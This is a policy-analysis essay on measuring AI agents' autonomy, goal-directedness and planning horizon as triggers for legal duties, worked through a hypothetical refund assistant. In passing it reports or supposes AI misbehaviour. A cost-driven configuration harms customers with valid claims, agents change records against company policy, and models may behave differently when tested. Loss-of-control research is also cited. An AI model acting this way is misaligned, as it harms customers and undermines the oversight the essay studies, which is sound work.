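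The customers' systems are harder to interpret. About 73% of the tool calls appeared to involve a human in some way, 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was more common on the simplest tasks (87%) than on highly complex ones (67%), where approving each step is less practical.

Claude made all these classifications. When people checked some of them, its labels of "no human involvement" were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was, so Anthropic treats the human-involvement figures as upper bounds. The figures could also miss some human involvement. If the refund retailer used Claude, Anthropic could see the model's request to pay $38, but perhaps not the screen on which a clerk approves it. Some of the riskiest calls were probably tests with no real effects.

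Very few organisations could produce such measurements. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. Outside researchers have no comparable records, and privacy restrictions prevent even Anthropic's own researchers from freely reading the underlying data to check the classifications.

### What developers publish

Someone without access to code or usage records has to rely on what developers disclose. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems available at the end of 2024, using Chan and colleagues' four characteristics to decide which qualified. Developers had released code for 49.3% of the systems and documentation for 70.1%, but only 19.4% had a published safety policy.

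The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, covers fewer systems in more depth. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used products. They found nothing for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The gaps were worst on safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty. Because the systems were chosen differently for the two editions, comparing their figures does not show whether disclosure improved.

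Developers disclose more about how users control an agent than about its safety. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent, and 10 show users detailed records of its actions. But 23 are fully closed source, so outsiders could not use Cihon and colleagues' method of inspecting the code.

Staufer and colleagues also rated each product on Feng and colleagues' five levels, which are defined by the user's role, from operator to observer. Most products span several levels. Claude Code ranges from 1 to 4, depending on whether the user has it plan or lets it act without approval. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, ranges from 1 to 3 while someone designs an agent and reaches 5 once the agent runs on automatic triggers. A single rating for such a product would describe either its most autonomous setting or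 a typical one, and either may not match how a particular customer uses it.

At least one other annotator reviewed each entry, and the team had to resolve discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 (under 3%). This rate isn't comparable with the kappas above, because a reviewer who reads a colleague's answer is more likely to accept it than to arrive at it independently.

Independent raters can agree well when the scale is specific. In *SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, two authors rated the autonomy reported in published studies. They agreed on 88% of the items both rated, with a kappa of 0.83. However, when they scored 16 recent cases themselves, they matched the project's automated scoring on only 10. The scale also covers only one kind of work, in which raters know what each step looks like, while a law on agents would have to cover refunds, recruitment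 and much else.

### What a measure of underspecification would be

Cihon and colleagues left out how specific an agent's goals are, because that depends on the model and on how people use the agent. Anyone measuring this has to choose between how loosely people instruct a system and how well the system can work from loose instructions. Chan and colleagues' definition concerns the second. A capable assistant that follows a detailed checklist has this ability but little room to use it, and the retailer could change that by deleting the checklist.

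Staufer and colleagues use something close to a yes-or-no test of ability. To enter their index, an agent had to reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and accept a high-level task without step-by-step instructions. Configurations B and C would probably both pass, so the test would not distinguish them.

Raters can also grade the instructions. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two authors independently rated how much each of 20 participants had delegated to AI, on a five-level scale. They gave the same level in 50% of cases and were never more than one level apart. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.65. Without partial credit, 50% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.38 if all five levels were equally common. Partial credit suits research on general patterns, but a one-level difference across a legal threshold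 would determine whether a company has legal duties. Delegation is also broader than underspecification, since a person can delegate a whole task with exact instructions.

Another candidate measure comes from Anthropic's study, in which Claude rated the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10. A low score meant that the agent seemed to follow explicit instructions, and a high score meant that it seemed to operate independently. Routine checks that a computer system was working averaged 8.0, and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6. Someone could have specified either job in full detail and then left it to run. The score therefore seems to combine how freely the agent chooses its method with whether it runs without a person involved, and the second is closer to directness of impact. Anthropic did not define criteria for each level and uses the score only to compare actions with each other.

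Counting how often an agent asks questions is easier. When Claude Code stopped itself, about 13% of the time it was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. But an agent that rarely asks may be good at working from loose instructions or may be guessing, and finding out which requires a separate check of its results.

The retailer could test the ability more directly by running the assistant on the same 100 old claims four times: with a full checklist, with only the refund policy, with the instruction to settle each claim fairly, and with the instruction to keep customers happy. An assessor would record how quickly the results got worse as the instructions became less detailed. If the assistant settled 95 claims correctly with the checklist and 90 with the policy alone, it would need little guidance on method, but if it settled only 40 correctly with the policy alone, it would need a lot.

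This test is least reliable when the instruction is vaguest, because people may disagree about what the right result is. It also gives more competent assistants higher scores, as OpenAI's definition of agenticness does, so the assessor should also count how often the assistant goes ahead and acts, whether or not it is right.

A study validating any of these measures would have to check whether the score predicts something that underspecification should cause. Agreement between raters would not be enough, because raters can agree on a score that captures the wrong property. For the refund assistant, a study could test whether versions with higher scores more often use methods that nobody at the retailer wrote down, such as asking for a second photograph. Nobody appears to have published such a study for AI agents.

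## Measuring goal-directedness and planning horizon

An inspector who reads the retailer's files can find configuration C's cost target and the notes it keeps between claims, but cannot tell from them how strongly the assistant pursues the target or how far ahead it plans. Researchers have developed mathematical measures of goal-directedness that use a system's behaviour instead of its code. Planning horizon has no established measure of its own, and people usually cite the length of the tasks a model can complete instead.

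### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour. For example, someone playing a chess program can predict its moves fairly well by assuming it wants to win, without knowing anything about its code. A court could apply this test without deciding whether software can really want anything.

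Orseau and colleagues (2018) calculated the probability that an observed system is a goal-directed agent rather than "just a device". Kenton and colleagues (2023) looked at how a system's behaviour changes when someone intervenes in its situation. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that Kenton's method needs a person to label the variables in advance and gives only a yes-or-no answer. They propose a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

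MEG is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal. The assessor starts with a possible goal and a list of the decisions the system makes. For every level of success at the goal, from the worst possible to the best, the assessor works out the most random behaviour that would achieve exactly that level. This covers systems that pursue the goal badly as well as those that pursue it well, and assumes as little else about them as possible. The assessor then finds which of these behaviours best predicts what the system did, and compares that prediction with treating every available action as equally likely. In symbols,

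MEG = max E[ Σ ( log *q*(*d*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here *d* is the action the system took in a decision, *n* is the number of actions it could have taken, and *q*(*d*) is the probability of *d* in that situation under the assumed behaviour. The sum covers all decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the maximum is reached at the level of success that best predicts that behaviour.

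MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assumes the mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time, so MEG is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5, or about 0.19 with natural logarithms. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moved at random would score zero.

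The same arithmetic works for the refund assistant. Suppose an auditor looks at claims where the first photograph already proves the damage, and asking for a second lowers refund costs because some customers give up. If C asks for a second photograph in 90% of those claims, it scores 0.37 for the goal of cutting costs. An assistant that asked in only 10% would also score 0.37, because it avoids the goal as systematically as C pursues it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

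A script that always asked for a second photograph would score 0.69, well above C, although it makes no plans and cannot choose how to pursue its goal. This fits Dennett's view, since we can predict the script perfectly by assuming it has the goal. But a regulator who relied on MEG alone would rate many ordinary scripts as highly goal-directed.

One of the paper's theorems could save an auditor from waiting a quarter to see how C affects costs. If a system's decisions affect a later outcome only through some intermediate outcomes, the system scores at least as high for the intermediate outcomes as for the later one. So if C can change the quarter's costs only through the number of claims that customers abandon each week, the goal should already be detectable in the weekly numbers.

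MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG only in a small simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along one edge. The score fell towards zero as they made the simulated agent's moves more random. It also fell when they enlarged the target area, even though the agent still moved optimally, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence of trying. To calculate MEG, an assessor must be able to run other behaviours in the same environment, so records of past behaviour are not enough. For the refund assistant, that would mean building a realistic simulation of its customers. The calculation may also be impractical for large systems.

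### Performance compared with ability

An incompetent system scores low on MEG however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, criticise earlier measures, including MEG, for confusing goal-directedness with task performance. (Tom Everitt worked on both papers.) They define it instead as the "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and measure it as

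GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*꜀ − *R*₀)

where *R* is the system's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*꜀ is the best average result that its own abilities would allow. A score of 1 means that the system makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

The difficulty is finding *R*꜀. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that divide into parts, tested each part separately, and calculated how well the model would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it had in isolation. All the tasks involved a simulated set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

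- In Information Gathering, the model builds the highest tower it can from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error, typically about 10% of the block's height.
- In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- In Plan and Execute, it also has to build the towers, while 20% of its actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt it.
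- The Combined task is the same as Plan and Execute, except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

For the two-block tower, the researchers first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which they added errors of that size to the true heights and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Towers of two random blocks average 15 cm. If a model's measuring ability would let it average 17 cm but it averages 16.5 cm, it scores 0.75, because it achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm gain over random choice.

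Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the scores are out of date. The study left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them.

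Most models did not fully use their abilities, even on such modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably measure them again, but did not. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than other models when it also had to plan the arrangement, so it got a lower score.

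The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when the researchers looked at how often a model measured a block or whether it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This consistency is encouraging for regulators, because a laboratory test is only useful if its results carry over to other tasks. But every task involved stacking or measuring blocks, and Everitt and colleagues think that establishing the measure would take hundreds of tasks across dozens of domains.

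Prompts also affected the results. On the two-block tower, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when its instructions included "really go for it" and worse when they included "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother", though the encouragement did not bring it up to its full ability. Because a retailer writes its own instructions, it could change its assistant's score without changing the model, so a developer's score for the model would not determine the score of the retailer's product.

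### Which measure a regulator should want

Suppose two assistants sort refund claims into valid and fraudulent. Half of the claims are fraudulent, and each assistant makes both kinds of mistake equally often. The weak assistant gets 70% right, which is the most it can. The strong one could get 95% right but gets 80% because it stops checking early.

| | Weak assistant that tries hard | Strong assistant that stops early |
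|---|---|---|
| Best possible result | 70% | 95% |
| Actual result | 70% | 80% |
| MEG per claim | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Everitt and colleagues' measure | 1.00 | 0.67 |

If heavier duties began at 0.8 on Everitt and colleagues' measure, they would cover the weak assistant and exempt the strong one, which has more control over what happens to claims. A regulator concerned with what a system can bring about today should therefore prefer MEG. Everitt and colleagues' measure is more useful for predicting the effect of an upgrade. If the retailer gave the weak assistant a fraud database that raised its best possible result to 95%, the assistant would probably make full use of the database.

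C is worrying because it keeps pursuing its target even when this harms customers with valid claims, and neither measure captures this. Everitt and colleagues observe that many ethical principles call for only partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. A regulator would learn more by testing C in cases where its target conflicts with a customer's rights and counting how often it pursues the target anyway.

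*Just Do It!?* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It examines "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate a computer, which is the tendency to continue a task when they should stop or reconsider. A language model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and judges whether the agent showed an undesirable intention and whether it fully carried that intention out. A weak agent that tries and fails would therefore meet only the first criterion. A regulator could use the first criterion to spot trouble early and the second to estimate present harm.

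In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a simulated grid towards a goal. They compared its moves with the best possible ones and examined its internal activity, where they found a rough map of the model's position and the goal's. Its moves were broadly consistent with that map. They conclude that tests of behaviour are not enough to establish how an agent represents and pursues its objectives. A retailer that rents a model over the internet could not examine its internal activity, so the developer would have to do it or give an inspector access.

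### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, expresses a model's ability as a length of time. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete a task that the model is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing.

To calculate it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or an estimate if it has no reliable times. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the model's predicted chance of success is

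*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which *p* is 0.8, which works out as *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 put the 50% horizon of the best public models at about 12 hours (range 5 to 61 hours) and their 80% horizon at about 1.5 hours (range 50 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes). METR thought companies' internal models had probably reached 16 hours or more at 50% and 3 to 4 hours at 80%.

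The two figures for public models correspond to a β of 2/3. Taken literally, the same curve gives a 99% horizon of 44 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more short tasks and be very sensitive to the method. For a company whose assistant pays out money, though, the 99% horizon may matter more than the 50% one.

The ranges are wide partly because few tasks are long enough to challenge the best models. METR (2026) reported in March that its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that changes to the analysis could move a model's horizon considerably. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% range for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The next table gives the results for that model.

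| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
| Publicly available tasks left out | 7 hours 11 minutes |

In the second row, better results on easy tasks surprisingly shortened the 50% horizon. Without the failures on those tasks, the fitted curve could fall more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. If a statute used the 50% horizon as its trigger, a developer could lower its official figure by making its model more reliable on trivial tasks.

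The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A stable doubling time is useful to forecasters but not to a regulator, who would have to classify a particular model.

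Newer models are even harder to measure. METR now warns that the tasks behind these figures give unreliable readings above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. The title of METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes AI R&D-relevant model capabilities as both "improving rapidly" and "getting harder to measure".

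Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

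### Why task length is only a proxy for planning

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how far ahead a system plans, and METR stresses that this measure is not how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go.

The time a task takes a person is related to the planning it requires, because METR chooses tasks that are hard to divide into independent pieces. Under its rules, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task. A long task often involves fixing one fault, finding another, and remembering what has already failed. But a task may also take a person eight hours because it requires unfamiliar knowledge or one difficult idea, neither of which involves a long chain of decisions.

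The time a task takes people does not rise steadily with its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A legal tier covering horizons of 5 to 20 minutes would separate models that hardly differ in ability.

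A product's planning horizon can also differ from the time horizon of the model it is built on. B and C could use the same model, and so share its time horizon, yet B plans for minutes and C for weeks because of the retailer's target and the notes that the scaffold keeps. METR chooses and adjusts a scaffold to bring out what a model can do, while a company may restrict the tools, memory or number of steps.

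METR's tasks also have clear instructions and mostly automatic scoring, while refund claims involve customers who leave things out or change their minds. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's benchmark with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a separate index of AI capability, and acknowledges that this index may not be the ideal measure and that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even if the true gap is much smaller, a regulator could not determine a product's horizon from a chart of models' horizons.

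An assessor could test a product's planning more directly. For example, the assessor could give C the same claims with its notes from the last day, the last week and the last month, repeat each run many times to allow for random variation, and record how much the older notes change its decisions. B, which keeps no notes, would show no effect. The test would measure how long earlier decisions influence later ones, which is close to Chan and colleagues' definition of long-term planning. But it would also pick up an assistant that merely remembers a customer's address, so the assessor would have to check whether the older notes serve a plan.

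### Whether agency depends on the observer's frame

All these tests require assessors to know which system they are measuring. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues argue that anyone attributing agency to a system must first choose a reference frame, meaning a set of commitments about how to describe it. They call these commitments arbitrary and argue that four key properties of agency depend on them.

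One of the four is individuality. An observer has to draw a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and nearly every agent allows several plausible boundaries. A second is that the system is the source of its own actions. In some cases, whether a system counts as an agent depends on which of several equally reasonable sets of causal variables the observer chooses.

The refund assistant illustrates both problems. If the boundary includes only the model, the system only produces text and retains nothing between calls. If the boundary also includes the scaffold, the system keeps notes, pays customers and pursues a target for a quarter. If it includes the retailer's staff as well, even configuration A is part of a system that plans and spends money. When a clerk approves a payment without reading it, an assessor could attribute the payment to either the clerk or the assistant.

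MEG depends on similar choices. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system can look aimless if the assessor doesn't think to measure the outcome it is pursuing. The score also depends on how many possible actions the assessor lists. An assistant that always takes the action that cuts costs most scores 0.69 per claim when the assessor lists two actions and 1.39 when the assessor lists four, even though it behaves the same way in both cases.

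An official score is still possible. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed relative to the road. For AI systems, a statute or standard would have to set this frame by specifying the system's boundary, the decisions and outcomes to measure, and the period of observation. Two assessors could then reach the same score, but it would describe the assistant only within that frame. A developer that could choose its own frame could draw the boundary around whichever component scored lowest.

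Frame-dependence is also a problem for a yes-or-no label, because the paper's claim is about whether a system is an agent at all. A label would need the same boundary rules, or the retailer could avoid it by splitting C into two programs.

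## Whether the measurements can support legal compliance

If a researcher rates an assistant's autonomy too high, the error usually costs little. If a regulator does the same, a company may have to pay for testing, insurance and supervision that it does not owe. A measurement that decides legal duties therefore has to meet six requirements:

- Repeatability: the same assessor gets the same result from the same system on another day.
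- Agreement: different assessors, working separately, get the same result.
- Validity: the result reflects the characteristic the law names, rather than something that often accompanies it.
- Resistance to gaming: a company can't improve its result without changing what the system does.
- Timeliness: the result arrives before the company needs it and stays true while the company relies on it.
- Bearable cost: a small company can afford the assessment.

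Companies may need to measure agenticness even if no legislature adopts a graded scheme. According to Nannini and colleagues, a draft EU standard on risk management requires providers to consider a system's level of autonomy when they identify its risks.

The table judges the four characteristics on the evidence from studies of code, instructions and behaviour.

| | Directness of impact | Underspecification | Goal-directedness | Planning horizon |
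|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Good for settings in a file | Unknown | Good in a fixed simulation with enough runs | Wide error ranges for models; untested for products |
| Agreement | Moderate | Moderate for a related rating of delegation | Untested | Untested |
| Validity | Good for formal permissions, weaker for real supervision | Not established | Promising on simple tasks | Doubtful, since time horizons measure task difficulty |
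| Resistance to gaming | Fair, if logs confirm the settings | Weak; a company can write instructions that the model ignores | Weak; a company can use a milder prompt for the test | Fair for memory settings |
| Timeliness | Quick to check, quickly out of date | Out of date when the instructions change | Slow; a new model needs a new test | Slow; the best models outlast the longest tasks |
| Cost | Low | Moderate | High; needs a realistic simulation | Low for memory settings, high for long tasks |

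Only directness of impact comes close to meeting all six criteria. An inspector can determine most of it by reading the scaffold and compare it with the logs.

### Errors near a threshold

Suppose duties apply to systems that score above 50 out of 100, and the score has a standard error of 5, so about two thirds of measurements fall within 5 points of the true score. A system with a true score of 48 should be exempt, but it will be measured above 50 about 34% of the time.

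The regulator can protect such companies by acting only on readings above 58.2, which is 50 plus 1.645 standard errors. A system truly at 50 then has a 5% chance of a wrongful finding, and one at 48 has a 2% chance. But a system truly at 58.2 has only a 50% chance of being caught, and that chance doesn't reach 95% until 66.4.

Averaging four assessments reduces the standard error to 2.5. The regulator can then act on averages above 54.1, and will catch a system whose true score is 58.2 about 95% of the time. This assumes the four assessors make independent mistakes. If all four overlook the payment command inside a tool called "resolve claim", averaging does not remove the error.

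A legislature can also set the margin to favour the public. It could impose a light duty, such as keeping logs, on every system with a measured score of at least 41.8. A system with a true score of 48 would then have about an 89% chance of having to keep logs, which is a small injustice compared with a wrongful fine.

Traffic police use margins of this kind. German police subtract 3 km/h from speed-camera readings up to 100 km/h and 3% from higher ones. In England and Wales, the limit for drivers is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, only the lower of two samples counts, and police have traditionally charged drivers only at 40 or above. That allowance is 14% of the limit, close to the 16% in the example above.

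Engineers can measure a breath analyser's error by feeding it gas with a known alcohol content. No reference agent has a known agenticness of 50, so nobody can calibrate an assessor in the same way. The standard error of 5 is invented, and nobody appears to have published a real one for a combined agenticness score. METR publishes error ranges for its time horizons, but the upper end can be more than ten times the lower end.

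### What assessors can agree on

In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) reviewed 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents and related systems to see whether they checked that their raters agreed. He found no agreement statistic that corrects for chance in 26 of them (47%). He judged that 18 others used an unsuitable statistic, gave only a raw percentage or left out what readers needed to interpret the figure, and that only 11 reported agreement properly.

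Caban then tested his own judgements by having three language models from different companies read all 55 papers and answer the same questions he had. The table gives the agreement among the four raters as Krippendorff's alpha, whose values of 0 and 1 mean the same as kappa's.

| What the raters had to decide | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Which agreement statistic the paper reports, if any | 0.83 |
| Whether the paper uses the statistic properly and, if not, what is wrong | 0.54 |
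| What kind of scale the paper's ratings use | 0.53 |
| How many raters there were and whether they stayed the same | 0.37 |

The raters agreed well when the paper stated the answer, but much less when they had to interpret the paper's design. For a law on agents, this suggests asking assessors whether the scaffold allows a payment without the user clicking to approve it, rather than how independent the assistant is.

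Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company complies with the law, 0.70 for safety ratings and 0.67 for exploratory research. Cihon and colleagues' ratings of agents' code had an overall kappa of 0.64, which would fall just short of the lowest level. The 0.80 minimum is a convention from research on labelling texts. If two classes are equally common, assessors with an alpha of 0.80 still disagree about one system in ten, so a regulator with 1,000 refund assistants to classify could expect about 100 disputes.

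Caban chose the papers in his review to illustrate different kinds of failure, so the percentages don't describe the whole field. He was the only human rater, and 8% to 10% of the quotations the language models gave as evidence do not appear in the papers. The four raters' estimates of the share of papers that fell short ranged from 61% to 84%. The count of 26 papers is more reliable because it comes from the question with an alpha of 0.83. The papers mostly evaluate how well or how safely AI systems perform, so the review is indirect evidence about ratings of agenticness.

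### Scores that are repeatable but wrong

Consistent measurements aren't necessarily valid. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had AI agents handle 2,160 simulated customer requests to an airline and a shop. A language model judged each conversation, while the benchmark's own scoring compared the final database with the correct one. When the model judged the same conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark only 56.2% of the time.

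Human annotators confirmed 11 conversations in which an agent had changed a record against company policy. In one, the agent cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow it to cancel, and the conversation ended politely. The judge passed at least 10 of the 11. A stronger model passed 6. When Im gave it the policy document, it failed all 11, but it also failed most of the correct conversations.

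A simple rule with no language model caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether the log recorded one. The rule had an advantage because the benchmark specifies in advance whether each task calls for a change, which a retailer would have to work out for its own claims. Still, the experiment is good evidence for basing legal findings on logs of actions rather than on an overall impression of a conversation.

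Assessors may also measure competence when a legal obligation depends on agenticness. *Defining AI Agents* includes a metric called the "Tool Dexterity Index". It gives an agent 1 point for the best use of a tool, subtracts 1 for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool, and divides the total by the number of opportunities. A refund assistant that always pays the right customer scores 1 and one that pays the wrong customer half the time scores 0, although both move money equally directly. Kearns (2025) describes a related problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. When statistical methods extract a model's capabilities from its benchmark scores, the extracted "capabilities" often reflect the model's size. An agenticness score built the same way could have the same flaw.

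In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated the validity of 19 studies of properties that could help an AI system escape human control. One of these properties is agency, which they divide into Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions. Three raters scored each study separately and settled differences by majority vote. Two of the three studies on agency came from METR. The raters found that one of these two did not adequately measure agency, and advised caution about the other.

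Overall, they rated the evidence for agency "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence and is not a probability. They calculated that a stricter rater would have called it "speculative" and a more generous one "highly plausible". A company whose legal duties depended on such a rating would have good reason to prefer some assessors to others.

Simulations add errors of their own. In a simulated quarter of claims for configuration C, another language model would probably play the customers. Caban cites an experiment in which agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. If C's requests for a second photograph raised the share of abandoned claims from 5% to 15%, a 9-point error could hide almost all of that 10-point increase.

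Caban argues that such errors compound. If a test keeps 70% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 80% when a model plays the customers and 75% when a judge scores the results, it keeps at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 42%. He presents this as a rule of thumb that assumes the errors are independent. He could not complete the calculation for any of the five benchmark set-ups he examined, because nobody had measured the validity of the scoring in a form he could use.

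### Systems that change after the assessment

A retailer can change its assistant the day after an assessment. Raising B's refund limit from $100 to $500 changes its directness of impact, but software could detect the new limit and update the classification at once. Adding a browser is harder to assess, because the assistant can then take actions that no list describes. A new model can alter how the assistant plans and pursues its target even if the retailer changes no settings. If the retailer rents the model over the internet, the developer may replace it, so the retailer would need a right to advance notice.

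Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, so a test result may not show how the product behaves in use.

The EU's AI Act already requires distinguishing small changes from large ones. Under Article 3(23), a change after launch can be a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues say the line between expected adaptation and substantial modification is particularly hard to draw for agents. For example, the retailer expected C to adapt its methods, but probably never considered C's second request for a photograph.

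A practical solution is to assess the most autonomous configuration the retailer might use. The retailer would declare a maximum refund, a list of tools and the longest time notes may be kept. It could then change anything within those bounds without a new assessment. It would have legal duties for autonomy it might never use, but it could avoid some by declaring narrower bounds that the scaffold enforces. Switching to a new model would still require new tests of goal-directedness.

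Studies of agents also lag behind the technology. The review Uuk and colleagues published in October 2026 covers models released up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind the most capable ones.

### What assessment costs and who pays

Running an agent through a set of test tasks is fairly cheap. A run of *SWE-bench Verified*, a set of 500 programming tasks, costs several hundred dollars with leading models, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). A run of a related benchmark that also uses images costs over $2,200 with the most expensive model. Having a language model check a 500-task benchmark for flaws adds only $200 to $400, according to *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026).

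These prices apply to one run of one configuration. If a test of the refund assistant cost $2,200, four runs of each of three configurations would cost $26,400. Repeating them after each quarterly model update would bring the total to $105,600 a year. Companies also cannot count on testing to become cheaper as AI does. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost of running benchmarks has stayed level or risen, although the price of a given level of performance has fallen dramatically.

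Legal compliance costs far more than computing time. ACT | The App Association's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) cites European Commission assessments that compliance costs hundreds of thousands of euros for a single high-risk product. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites a German AI Association estimate of €300,000 a year, with more than €200,000 for certification and €100,000 for staff. Industry advocates brought both figures into the debate, and both cover much more than measuring a system. No comparable figure seems to exist for assessing agenticness alone.

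The provider normally pays. A cost of €300,000 a year is 30% of revenue for a company with sales of €1 million, but 0.06% for one with sales of €500 million. According to Pinsent Masons, the Commission has acknowledged that disproportionate costs could keep smaller companies out of the AI market. Its proposed amendments to the AI Act extended simplified quality-management rules from the smallest firms to small and medium-sized ones, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act*. The Commission also warned in its proposal, published on IPEX, that missing standards and delays in appointing assessment bodies could raise costs significantly.

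Illinois exempts small developers from its audit requirement. Developers of the most advanced models must hire an independent auditor every year if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audits begin in January 2028 and that the law sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Those rules matter because an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient.

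A duty based on agenticness would apply to many companies far below that threshold, including the refund retailer. Either the assessment has to be very simple or somebody else has to pay for part of it. Scaffold suppliers could do some of the work once for all their customers, for example by building software that reports which commands run without approval.

### Whether a label is easier to apply

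Supporters of graded schemes can fairly reply that deciding whether a system is an agent also requires judgement, which may be just as unreliable as grading. There is almost no direct evidence on either side. Nobody appears to have published a study of how often independent assessors agree when they apply a legal definition of "agent" to the same systems.

The two AI Agent Indexes come closest, because their teams had to decide which products to include. For the first, Casper and colleagues excluded products that were not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT-4o, but allowed themselves some discretion over systems that did not strictly fit their criteria. For the second, Staufer and colleagues screened 95 candidates against set criteria and examined the ambiguous ones in depth before deciding.

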